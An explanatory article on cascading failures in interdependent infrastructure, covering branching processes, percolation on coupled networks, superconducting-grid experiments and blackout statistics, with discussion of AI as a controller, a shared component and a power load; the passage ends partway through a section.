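# Cascading failures and feedback loops in infrastructure run by AI

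## What are cascading failures and feedback loops, and where does AI come in?

In a cascading failure, one part of a system fails and causes other parts to fail, which then cause further failures. Power grids are the textbook example. When a transmission line shuts off, its current immediately shifts to the lines around it. Any line already close to its limit then overloads and disconnects too, shifting current to the remaining lines. Computer networks can fail the same way when traffic from a failed router overwhelms the routers that take over its work. Banks can also fail this way when one bank cannot pay its debts, leaving its creditors unable to pay theirs.

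Operators use AI to help run power grids, airspace and communications, and many of them rely on models from the same few companies. The data centres that run those models also need power, water and telecommunications.

### Loops and stability

If the traffic signal at a busy junction goes dark, cars queue and some drivers turn off into side streets. These are narrow and fill quickly, and soon a queue stretches back across the next junction, where cars with a green light can't move. Their drivers start looking for side streets too. This is a reinforcing loop, a chain of effects that returns to its start and enlarges the original change. Engineers call it "positive feedback", where "positive" means only that the effect adds to its cause. Meanwhile, other people hear about the jam on the radio and leave an hour later or take the train, so fewer cars arrive and the queues shorten. That is a balancing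 loop, or negative feedback, which counteracts the original change. Both loops operate at once, and whether the jam spreads depends on which is stronger and which is quicker. Speed matters because a radio warning that comes after the side streets are full doesn't help the drivers already in them.

Mathematicians treat such a case as a dynamical system, a set of quantities with a rule for how they change over time. Here the quantities are the numbers of cars on each street, and their values at a given moment are the system's state. The rule calculates the number of cars on each street a minute later by adding the cars that arrive and subtracting those that leave. An equilibrium is a state that the rule doesn't change, such as a queue of 20 cars that cars join and leave at the same rate. The equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

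Say a stalled lorry adds 10 cars to that queue of 20. If this excess shrinks to 0.8 of its size each minute, it goes from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and falls below one car after 11 minutes. If waiting cars block the exits, so that the excess grows to 1.2 times its size each minute, it goes from 10 to 12 to 14.4 and passes 60 after ten minutes. The same junction can have a multiplier of 0.8 at noon and 1.2 at rush hour. The multiplier can also depend on the size of the disturbance, so a junction that recovers from a small one may not recover from a large one. Within the same hour, an excess of 10 cars can drain away, while an excess of 50 reaches back to the next junction, blocks it and so raises the multiplier.

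### How far a cascade runs

To estimate how many parts a cascade will take down, researchers use a simpler quantity, the branching ratio: the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) sets it out for power outages in the language of family trees. Each "parent" outage produces a random number of "children", the children produce children of their own, and the ratio, written $\lambda$, is the average number of children per parent. One initial failure leads on average to $\lambda$ failures in the next generation, $\lambda^2$ in the one after, and so on. Counting the first failure, the average total is

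$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda} \quad \text{for } \lambda < 1.$$

At a ratio of 0.5, one failure leads to an average total of 2, including itself. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At exactly 1, every generation averages one failure, so the total has no finite average. Above 1, each generation is larger on average than the one before. At 1.5, the tenth generation after the first failure averages about 58 failures. A real network has a limited number of parts, so the cascade ends when no parts are left to fail or when someone interrupts it.

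Cascades vary widely in size around the average. Suppose the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent rare events. At a ratio of 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first failure, but a few are so large that the standard deviation is 30 around an average of 10. Even at a ratio of 1.5, about 42% of cascades die out by chance. A long run of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that the ratio is low.

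*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports a measured average of 0.28 further outages for each transmission line outage, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. This average combines calm days and bad ones. A branching process counts failures but includes none of the physics of a grid, so it doesn't explain why one line's failure leads to another's.

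### Tight coupling

Whether a fault spreads depends partly on how much time and slack lie between one part and the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this central to the study of accidents after 1979, when over half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures involved, but the failures interacted. Parts are tightly coupled when the link between them is so direct and fast that there is little time or slack to stop a fault from crossing it. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling: processing cannot wait, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those that designers put in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder or improvise, and so prevent some of the further failures that a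 fault would otherwise cause.

Perrow distinguishes coupling from complexity, which he defines as the potential for parts to interact in ways nobody planned for. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it gives way, everyone understands what is happening, but nobody can isolate the damage. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow claims that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, some combination of small faults will eventually defeat the safeguards. He calls the resulting accident "normal" because it is inherent to the system, even if it rarely happens. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if a single accident could kill hundreds of people.

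Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's diagnosis but reject his pessimism. They argue that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. But engineers can also simplify a system, remove the hazard or loosen the coupling. Their example is air traffic control. Its designers deliberately divided it into sectors and flight phases with few, tightly regulated handovers, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow himself says something similar, that separation rules and narrow routes decoupled the system "somewhat". So coupling is partly a design choice, and later designers can undo the decoupling, for instance by adding a fast new link between sectors that used to work separately.

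### How infrastructures depend on one another

Faults also spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) is the standard account of this. Its cases include the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and the California power crisis. As quoted in *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015), it distinguishes a dependency, in which the state of one infrastructure influences another, from an interdependency, in which each influences the other.

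They divide these links into four kinds, and Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions in a course on health care systems. A physical link carries material. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station, and each needs what the other supplies. A cyber link carries information, as when a grid relies on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer systems operators use to monitor and control remote equipment. A geographic link exists when systems are close together. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, a fire can cut both, though neither failure causes the other. Logical links are all the rest, and they often involve human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the roads become congested.

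The fire under the bridge is a common-mode failure, in which many parts fail together because they share something, in this case a location. It is not strictly a cascade, but it can start cascades in several systems at once.

Two-way links between networks can make cascades much larger, as a hypothetical example shows. Each failure in a power grid causes an average of 0.5 further failures in the grid, and the same is true within a telecoms network. If the two are not connected, both are safe, and an incident involves an average of 2 failures, including the first. If they are connected so that each failure in one also causes 0.4 failures in the other, every failure directly causes 0.9 more, and the average rises to 10. If the 0.4 becomes 0.6, every failure causes 1.1 more, and the cascade can grow without limit even though neither network is any weaker on its own. When the numbers differ between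 networks, analysts put them in a matrix and replace the single ratio with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which failures multiply per generation in the long run.

### AI as controller

AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport and communications, and it cannot run without data centres, power, water and telecommunications, according to *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they are still fighting. They think adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks, and that the stakes depend on where AI is used. A faulty model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system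 at a utility may cut off power or water.

In some places AI is a controller, meaning its output determines, or helps determine, what the infrastructure does next. This matters more for cascades when the AI acts on its own than when it only recommends, because a person who must approve each step adds delay, which loosens coupling.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a well-documented system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), that only makes recommendations. It combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing to predict congestion. The FAA launched it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it would extend it to all 22 en route control centres, as Ryan reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). Specialists in Washington analyse the data and send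 scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. After the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft, according to Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

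By that description, SMART is loosely coupled to the aircraft it helps to schedule. It is also very new. The FAA credits it with helping to reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks, saving each an average of 10 minutes. For comparison, the country had more than 3,500 aircraft in the air at one moment on the afternoon of the ground stop. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the initial rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, some of them about a planned 90-day evaluation. The national expansion came 50 days after the launch, and the announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

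Electric utilities use AI to balance load and detect anomalies in the grid, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes uses across critical infrastructure that range from dashboards added to SCADA, through real-time load management, to recent tools in which several AI agents support a decision. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines, rather than only answering questions.) A dashboard or an anomaly alert leaves the action to a person. "Load management" covers both software that adjusts equipment directly and software that advises a control room. These general statements from trade and policy writers are fair evidence that operators use AI widely, but they show little about how much authority operators give it.

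Cloud computing is better suited to AI that acts on its own. Ordinary software there already restarts crashed servers and redirects traffic without waiting for approval, because outages unfold faster than engineers can read the logs. An AI agent for repairing cloud services can diagnose a fault and propose a fix with read-only access, and the same model can apply the fix itself if it has permission to change settings. Letting it do so shortens many outages but removes an engineer's chance to catch a wrong diagnosis before the fix is applied.

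In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) consider AI that works through physical equipment in critical infrastructure, where operators use it for monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support. They argue that systems built for statistically familiar uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, which fall outside the assumptions they were trained on. If so, an AI controller's record on ordinary days overstates how well it will do when a cascade begins, which is another reason to care who makes the final decision.

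### AI as shared component

A model can also cause failures in many places because many operators use it at once. Companies build most current AI products on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own tasks. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that this saves money but lets a minor defect in one model turn up everywhere the model is used, so safety failures may be correlated. This resembles the cable and the power line under one bridge, except that the users of a model may be a continent apart and not know that they share it.

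A human check helps less when many operators rely on the same system than it does with a single controller. If fifty utilities receive the same wrong forecast and their engineers have nothing else to compare it with, their approvals add little protection. SMART is also a small example of this, since one system has advised centres across the whole country since November, though each facility can decline the advice.

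In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and protect it as a whole, with measures including closer public-private coordination and information sharing (ARI, 2026). According to the summary in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argues that other critical sectors already depend on AI, that frontier companies and computing power are concentrated, and that one attack could affect many industries. Concentration makes such a spread possible, but its likelihood depends on what each customer can do when a shared model is unavailable or wrong, which varies from firm to firm.

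### AI as load

AI also affects the grid and the waterworks when it neither controls them nor advises their operators, because data centres use large amounts of power and water. The physical effect on the supplier is the same whatever the model is used for. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, US states and localities competed for data centres with cheap tariffs and tax incentives, but policy shifted as concern about reliability and affordability grew, as with Texas Senate Bill 6. Utilities also risk building for demand that never arrives, in which case they and their customers may have to pay for the unused equipment.

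The dependence becomes two-way once essential services rely on the data centre's computing. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) warns that US agencies and infrastructure operators are rapidly adopting AI that executes tasks without human oversight, so an interruption at a data centre could set off failures elsewhere.

AI that helps run a power grid can create a reinforcing loop if it also draws power from that grid. If a fault cuts power to a data centre, the models there stop responding. A grid operator who used them to forecast demand or locate faults then works more slowly, so the outage lasts longer and more data centres lose power. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar possibility in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI runs.

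Both chains are conjectures about what deployed systems could do, and they need several things to go wrong together: the data centre exhausts its backup power, the provider cannot move the work to another region, and the operator cannot manage by hand. Pendleton and colleagues are uneasy about relying on manual operation because they expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene in real time. A utility that keeps enough engineers who can run the network without AI has slack in Perrow's sense, and letting them go would couple it more tightly to its AI supplier even if its equipment stayed the same.

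## When does a local failure break up a whole network?

The branching ratio counts failures but leaves out which parts of a network connect to which. Percolation theory includes these connections and describes when the surviving or infected parts form one large connected piece. Its basic models assume that a part works only while it belongs to that piece. The parts, such as power stations or servers, are called nodes, and the lines or cables between them are called links. A node's degree is the number of links it has.

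### One network

An Erdős–Rényi network has a very large number of nodes, $n$, and each pair is linked at random with probability $k/n$, so a node has $k$ links on average. If $k$ is small, the network consists of many tiny clusters. If $k$ is large enough, one cluster, called the giant component, holds a fixed share of the nodes however large the network is.

To find its share, $S$, pick any node. The chance that it links to one particular other node, and that this other node belongs to the giant component, is $kS/n$. The chosen node lies outside the giant component only if this fails for every other node, which has probability $(1-kS/n)^n$, or $e^{-kS}$ for large $n$. The probability of lying outside is also $1-S$, so

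$$S = 1 - e^{-kS}.$$

$S=0$ always solves this equation, and a giant component exists only if there is another solution. For very small $S$, the right-hand side is about $kS$, and its slope falls as $S$ grows. If $k$ is below 1, the right-hand side is smaller than $S$ for every positive $S$, so there is no giant component. If $k$ is above 1, the right-hand side starts out larger than $S$ and equals it at exactly one positive value of $S$. The giant component holds 18% of the nodes at $k=1.1$, 58% at 1.5, and 98% at 4. This phase transition is gradual because the giant component grows from zero without a jump. Epidemiologists use the same equation for the share of a population that an infection eventually reaches, and researchers have begun to apply percolation to populations of AI agents.

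If random failures leave a share $p$ of the nodes in a network that averaged $k$ links per node, each survivor has $pk$ links to other survivors on average, so the network breaks up when $pk$ drops to 1. With four links per node, it can lose almost 75% of its nodes at random before that happens. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews this threshold and its extensions.

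### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other. Every node in network A has one partner in network B, and if either fails, so does the other. For example, a power station needs a communication node to control it, and the communication node needs electricity.

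The cascade starts when a random share of A's nodes fails, which causes their partners in B to fail. The failures in A also disconnect some healthy nodes from A's giant component, so these fail too, along with their partners. Because B is wired differently, losing those partners disconnects other nodes in B, and their failure causes more nodes in A to fail. This continues until no more nodes fail.

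Let $x$ be the share of nodes still working at the end. A pair of partners works if it meets three conditions. It survived the first failure, which has probability $p$. Its node in A links to at least one working node, which has probability $1-e^{-kx}$ by the same reasoning as before. Its node in B does too, with the same probability. The wiring of B is independent of the wiring of A, so the probabilities multiply:

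$$x = p\,(1-e^{-kx})^2.$$

To find the threshold, write $y$ for $kx$, a node's average number of working neighbours, and rearrange:

$$pk = \frac{y}{(1-e^{-y})^2}.$$

The right-hand side is large when $y$ is close to zero and large again when $y$ is large. Its lowest value, at $y \approx 1.256$, is about 2.455. If $pk$ is below 2.455, no value of $y$ satisfies the equation, and the only remaining solution is $x=0$. (The abstract of the team's 2009 preprint gives 2.445, but the derivation in the preprint and the published article both give 2.4554.)

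This derivation treats a node's chances in A and B as independent, even though the cascade has passed between them many times. Molloy (2012), in *Sets that are connected in two random graphs*, proved that the result is still correct. Below the threshold, almost certainly no group of more than two nodes is connected in both networks.

With four links per node, the threshold is $p = 0.614$, so two coupled networks can survive the loss of at most 38.6% of their nodes. Solving the equations gives these shares of nodes still working:

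| Nodes removed at the start | One network alone | Two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

At a loss of 20%, coupling adds little damage, so a planner who tested only failures of that size would see no sign of what happens at 39%.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the blackout that affected much of Italy on 28 September 2003. They mapped the real locations of power stations and internet servers and assumed that each server draws power from the nearest station. In the example that Havlin and colleagues describe, one station fails and four servers lose power, which cuts three more servers off from the main cluster. The stations that rely on these servers shut down, and the failure spreads to more than half of the system. The map shows how such a cascade could spread, but it is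 weak evidence of what happened that night because the researchers assumed which stations and servers depend on each other.

### Why the collapse is abrupt

Two coupled networks cannot have a very small giant component, although a single network can. Suppose that only 1% of the nodes still work, at four links per node. A node then has about a 4% chance of linking to a working node in A and the same chance in B. It needs both links to keep working, and the chance of both is only about 0.15%, well below the 1% needed to sustain the working share. A small working core therefore always shrinks to nothing. At the threshold, the core still holds 31% of all nodes, and the next loss takes it to zero.

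Much of this damage comes from failures passing back and forth between the networks. Molloy considers two undamaged networks with exactly the threshold number of links, 2.455 per node. Each network alone would have a giant component containing about 89% of the nodes, and the two components would share 79%. But some of the shared nodes rely on routes through nodes outside the overlap, so they fail too, and only 51% of the nodes remain when the failures stop.

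A collapsing network can seem to be stabilizing for most of the collapse. In the example with 39% of nodes removed, the share of nodes still working is 54% after the first stage, 45% after the second and 37% after the fifth. The losses then slow, leaving 33% after the tenth stage and 29% after the twentieth. Around the thirtieth, the share falls from about 20% to zero within a few stages. Havlin and colleagues show the same long plateau and sudden drop in simulations of 128,000 nodes.

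In *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025) explain the plateau with the branching ratio. At the threshold the ratio is 1, so the damage neither grows nor dies away quickly. But each failure leaves the remaining nodes with fewer links, which slowly pushes the ratio above 1. In an epidemic the ratio falls instead, because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

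They also calculate how much initial damage brings down a network already at its threshold. The chance of collapse depends on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by the size of the network. By that rule, 100 simultaneous failures among a million nodes are as likely to cause a collapse as 10 among a thousand, even though the first is 0.01% of the nodes and the second is 1%. A larger network near its threshold can therefore collapse from a proportionally smaller shock.

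### Hubs

Many real networks have a few nodes with very high degree, called hubs, and many nodes with only one or two links. In a single network, this broad spread of degrees protects against random failure, because most failures hit minor nodes and the hubs keep the rest connected. If the spread is broad enough, the giant component survives the random loss of any fraction of the nodes below 100%.

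A broad spread in the number of links per node helps a single network withstand random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for coupled networks. They compared pairs of networks with 50,000 nodes each and four links per node on average, and the broader the spread, the fewer random failures it took to destroy the pair. One reason is that partners are matched at random, so a hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one link. The hub then fails as easily as its partner does. The other reason is that, for a given average number of links, a network with a few hubs must also have many nodes with few links, and those are the easiest to cut off. A communications company whose own network withstands random failures therefore can't assume that it still will once its hubs depend on someone else's minor substations.

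### Partial dependence

Most real systems have some nodes that can keep working on their own, such as servers with emergency power. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, modelled two networks in which only a fraction of each network's nodes depend on the other. They found that the networks collapse abruptly when this fraction is large and gradually when it is small.

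The threshold between gradual and abrupt collapse has an exact value when the two networks have the same average degree and every node in B depends on A. If more than about 20.8% of the nodes in A depend on B, B's giant component disappears abruptly. If fewer do, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but the giant component shrinks smoothly to zero. At the threshold, with four links per node, B breaks up only after A has lost 54% of its nodes at the start, compared with 38.6% under full dependence. About a fifth of A's nodes still work at that point.

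This case roughly resembles a grid and the data centres it supplies. Nearly every data centre needs the grid, so the open question is how much of the grid stops when the data centres do. That fraction stays low if engineers can run the grid without AI. The 20.8% figure applies to randomly wired networks and is not a reliable safety limit for a real one.

### A test with superconductors

Nobody can test a national grid by removing 39% of it, but physicists have built small systems that follow similar rules. For *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (2022), Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues made two grids of indium oxide, which loses its electrical resistance at about 3 kelvin. The segments of a grid lose their resistance at slightly different temperatures. In the comparison with percolation, a superconducting segment counts as working and a segment with normal resistance counts as failed.

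The team stacked the grids with a film between them that conducts heat but blocks current. Current connects the segments within a grid, and heat makes the two grids depend on each other. When a segment fails, it heats the segment above or below it, which may then fail too. That pushes current onto other segments in the second grid. Some of them fail and heat segments in the first grid.

Each grid changed gradually between the two states when measured separately. When a current of about 15 microamperes or more ran through both at once, they changed together and abruptly, as the theory predicts. They also showed hysteresis, in that they had to be colder to regain superconductivity than they were when they lost it. If an infrastructure behaves like this, it needs better conditions to recover than it would have needed to keep running.

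*The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of the coupled grids' resistance just past the threshold. The resistance stayed almost level for up to thousands of seconds, although the underlying physical interactions take microseconds or less, and then dropped suddenly. The average branching ratio during this plateau was 1 at the threshold, less than 1 on one side of it and more than 1 on the other. The plateau lengthened with the cube root of the number of segments, as in the abstract model. The grids were becoming superconducting in these recordings, which corresponds to repair, but the team expects failure to follow the same course.

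The same abrupt change can happen in a single network. In *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025) produced it by running enough current through one grid for its segments to heat one another. At 100 microamperes, the change was abrupt when the grid sat on glass, which holds heat in, but still gradual on silicon, which carries heat away. On silicon it became abrupt at 170 microamperes. So whether a grid changes gradually or abruptly can depend on how well its surroundings absorb the side effects of a failure.

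*Interdependent-Network Criticality without a Second Network* (Gotesdyner, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a grid of vanadium dioxide, which changes from an insulator to a metal as it warms. Above about 5.5 volts, the change became abrupt. The branching ratio is the average number of further switching events that each event triggers. In every run that ended in collapse, this ratio rose above 1 and stayed there, sometimes for thousands of seconds before the collapse. In runs where it stayed below 1, the grid did not collapse during the measurement. Power-grid operators would value such an early warning, but even in this small device the researchers could not tell which switching event had triggered which, so they had to estimate the ratio indirectly.

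Heat also weakens as it spreads, whereas a dependency link in the abstract model passes on failure with full force over any distance. In the simulations in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026), long-range coupling could therefore keep the grids superconducting as they warmed, although it tends to destabilise networks in abstract models. A company that relies a little on each of many distant suppliers may resemble the heated grid more than the abstract one.

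These studies all come from overlapping teams centred on Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and Shlomo Havlin, who helped create the 2010 model, is an author of each. They are good evidence that the mathematics describes some real materials, but only tests against real grids can show whether power stations and servers depend on one another in the same way.

### The assumptions that matter

The most contested assumption is that networks are wired at random. Power lines and cables mostly connect places that are close together, and *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) argued that coupling does not generally make the breakdown of such networks more abrupt. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) simulated two square lattices and found that any dependence between them made the collapse abrupt. A single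 lattice held together until it had lost about 41% of its nodes, while a fully coupled pair held together only until it had lost 17%.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where a node's partner is, meaning the node it depends on in the other network. As Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*, two lattices break up gradually if partners are at the same position in each lattice, and abruptly if they are far apart or random. When partners are close, damage spreads from one network to parts of the other that are already damaged. In their own simulations, which place the nodes on a line and vary the number of long links, networks with partners at the same position collapsed abruptly when long links were common and gradually when they were rare. With random partners, the collapse was always abrupt. By this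 account, a substation is safer if it depends on a local control room than on a model running in a distant data centre, which is closer to the random case.

Overlapping links help for a similar reason. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) distinguishes links that two networks share from those found in only one. If the shared links dominate, the pair breaks up gradually, because a failure that splits one network splits the other in the same place and leaves little further damage to pass back. According to the review *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016), this was the case for human protein interactions, the nervous system of a roundworm and air routes between major US airports. Running cables along power lines might bring the same benefit, but it would expose both to the same fire.

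The models also treat a node as either working or failed. A real power station can run at half output, and one that loses contact with its control centre can often keep its last settings for a while. The models count everything outside the giant component as failed, but a region cut off from the main grid may still have power if it has its own generators. These simplifications make the models too pessimistic. The models can also be too optimistic, because they ignore how much load the surviving nodes must carry.

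Failed nodes also never recover in the basic model. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) describes models in which they return to service later. These models can show hysteresis, and a finite network can flip back and forth between a mostly working state and a mostly failed one. Repair therefore changes the kind of behaviour to expect as well as the numerical results. Valdez and colleagues stress that such models show which mechanisms are possible but cannot precisely predict how a particular system will behave.

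Finally, the model doesn't include operators. Valdez and colleagues suggest that operators could intervene during the plateau, when a small effort could stop the cascade. Whether they would have time depends on how long each stage lasts, which the model doesn't specify. In the example with 39% of nodes removed, the collapse takes about 30 stages. A repair crew would have more than a day if each stage took an hour, but at most about half a minute if automated systems passed failures on within a second.

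## How does overload spread, and do the models match real blackouts?

In percolation models, a part fails when it loses contact with the rest of the network. In a power grid, a part that is still connected can also fail, because it has to take on the power that failed parts were carrying.

Suppose five parallel lines carry 100 megawatts each from a power station to a city. If one fails, the other four must carry 125 each. They all overload and the city loses power if each has a capacity of 120, but they hold if each has a capacity of 130. The outcome depends on whether each line can carry 25% more than its normal load. Even the 130-megawatt lines would overload if two failed at once, because the remaining three would have to carry about 167 each.

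Real lines differ in capacity, so one weak line can bring down stronger ones. Suppose the four remaining lines can carry 120, 130, 170 and 260, a total of 680, well above the 500 the city needs. Each line takes an equal share of 125, which overloads the weakest. The other three then carry 167 each, and the line rated at 130 fails. The last two carry 250 each, so the line rated at 170 fails, and the strongest line can't carry 500 alone. If the weakest line could carry 126, all four lines would keep working.

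### Spare capacity in a network

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, extended this idea to whole networks. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy or data along the shortest route between them. A node's load, $L$, is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

$$C = (1+\alpha)L,$$

where $\alpha$ is the spare capacity, the same percentage for every node. When a node fails, traffic switches to the next shortest routes, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too.

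Researchers removed single nodes from networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs. Removing a random node usually did little damage. But when nodes had 20% spare capacity, removing the one with the highest load made more than 3,000 others fail or lose their connection. Even at 100% spare capacity, meaning every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected piece shrank by more than a fifth. In a network where every node had three links, no single removal caused a cascade even at 5% spare capacity, because no node carried an outsized share of the traffic. On a map of the western US power grid, with 4,941 nodes, removing the most heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected even at 100% spare capacity.

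The next part to fail can be far from the last one. Witthaut and Timme (2015), in *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures*, applied the same rule to links instead of nodes and found cascades that jumped to distant parts of the network, because traffic that loses one route may take a completely different one.

### Thresholds

Sometimes whether a part fails depends on the share of its neighbours that have failed. A factory with two suppliers may have to stop when one of them does, while a factory with ten can usually keep running. Duncan Watts modelled this in 2002 by giving each node a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must fail before it does. *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) defines a cascade as global if it reaches a fixed share of the nodes however large the network is.

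In Watts's model, a small shock can cause a global cascade only if the average number of links per node falls within a certain range. *Threshold cascade dynamics on coevolving networks* (2023) explains both limits. With too few links, the network has no giant component for a cascade to cross. With too many, each failure is such a small share of a node's neighbours that hardly any node reaches the threshold at which it fails.

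The edges are easy to calculate for a random network. Say a node fails once a fifth of its neighbours have failed. A node with five links or fewer then fails as soon as one neighbour does, while a node with six needs two failed neighbours. Follow a link from a failed node to a neighbour. If the network averages $z$ links per node, the number of other links that this neighbour has follows a Poisson distribution with mean $z$. The neighbour fails if it has at most four others, and it then exposes the nodes at the ends of those links. The branching ratio early in the cascade is therefore

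$$\lambda = \sum_{j=0}^{4} j\,\frac{e^{-z}z^{j}}{j!}.$$

The ratio is 0.5 at an average of half a link per node, rises to 1.94 at three links, and falls to 0.34 at eight. It is above 1 only between about 1.02 and 5.76 links per node.

The upper edge is more dangerous. At 5.7 links per node, about 89% of initial failures never spread far, but the other 11% take down over 99% of the network. This happens because once enough nodes have failed, even well-connected ones reach their thresholds.

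The window also depends on the thresholds. If a third of a node's neighbours have to fail before it does, instead of a fifth, the ratio never exceeds 0.84 and the window disappears. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) finds that raising the average threshold can also shrink or close the window in networks where thresholds vary from node to node. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), variation in the thresholds tends to widen the window.

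### Branching ratios from outage records

Utilities record when each transmission line goes out of service, but not which outage caused which. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) group outages by the time between them. An outage starts a new cascade if it comes an hour or more after the previous one. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation. They chose these thresholds because operators usually finish responding within an hour, and automatic protection within a minute.

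One study found 6,687 cascades among 10,942 automatic outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. In 84% of the cascades, no more outages followed the first generation of outages.

The branching ratio can be estimated by dividing the number of outages after the first generation by the total number of outages. The published counts give a value between 0.22 and 0.39, depending on how many lines failed together in each generation. This range is far below 1 and includes the average of 0.28 reported in the 2017 study of weather and outages.

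But a cascade became more likely to continue after its first generation, which a single average doesn't show. The first generation led to a second in only 16% of cases, while later generations led to another in 55%, according to the same counts. Each outage may weaken the grid and make the next more likely, or the long cascades may happen during storms that keep damaging lines. The timing rule can't distinguish these explanations, because if lightning hits two lines ten minutes apart, the rule counts the second outage as a result of the first.

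The records also show where outages spread. In 23% of steps from one generation to the next, the same line failed again after returning to service. In 17% a neighbouring line failed, and in 60% a line further away. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of network, and an eighth covered more than 400. Models in which failures pass only between neighbours, including Watts's, fit these records poorly. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, propose a different map, on which cascades do spread locally because it links lines whose outages tend to follow one another.

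### What heavy tails show

Most blackouts are small, but a few are very large. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) reports evidence from outage data that blackout sizes follow a power law, under which the probability of a size falls as a fixed power of that size. A branching process produces such a law when its ratio, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is exactly 1. The probability of $n$ failures then falls as $n^{-3/2}$ and the probability of at least $n$ falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so a cascade is a tenth as likely to reach $100n$ failures as to reach $n$. In a Poisson branching process, about 8% of cascades reach 100 failures at a ratio of 1, compared with about two in 100 billion at a ratio of 0.5.

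A heavy tail is good evidence that the average past blackout is a poor guide to the worst future one. It is weaker evidence that the grid operates at a critical point, because a mixture of conditions can also produce large cascades. Suppose the ratio is 0.2 for 99% of initial failures and 0.95 for the other 1%. Outage records would then show an average ratio of 0.30, close to what utilities find. Yet about 4% of the cascades that start at 0.95 would reach 100 failures, and practically none of the others would. A planner would want to know which explanation is right, because it makes sense to strengthen the whole grid if it is always near critical, and otherwise to prepare for a few bad days.

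### Some links help, too many hurt

In the percolation models of Buldyrev and colleagues, dependence between two networks only does harm. Brummitt and colleagues studied the case where a connected network can also absorb some of the load.

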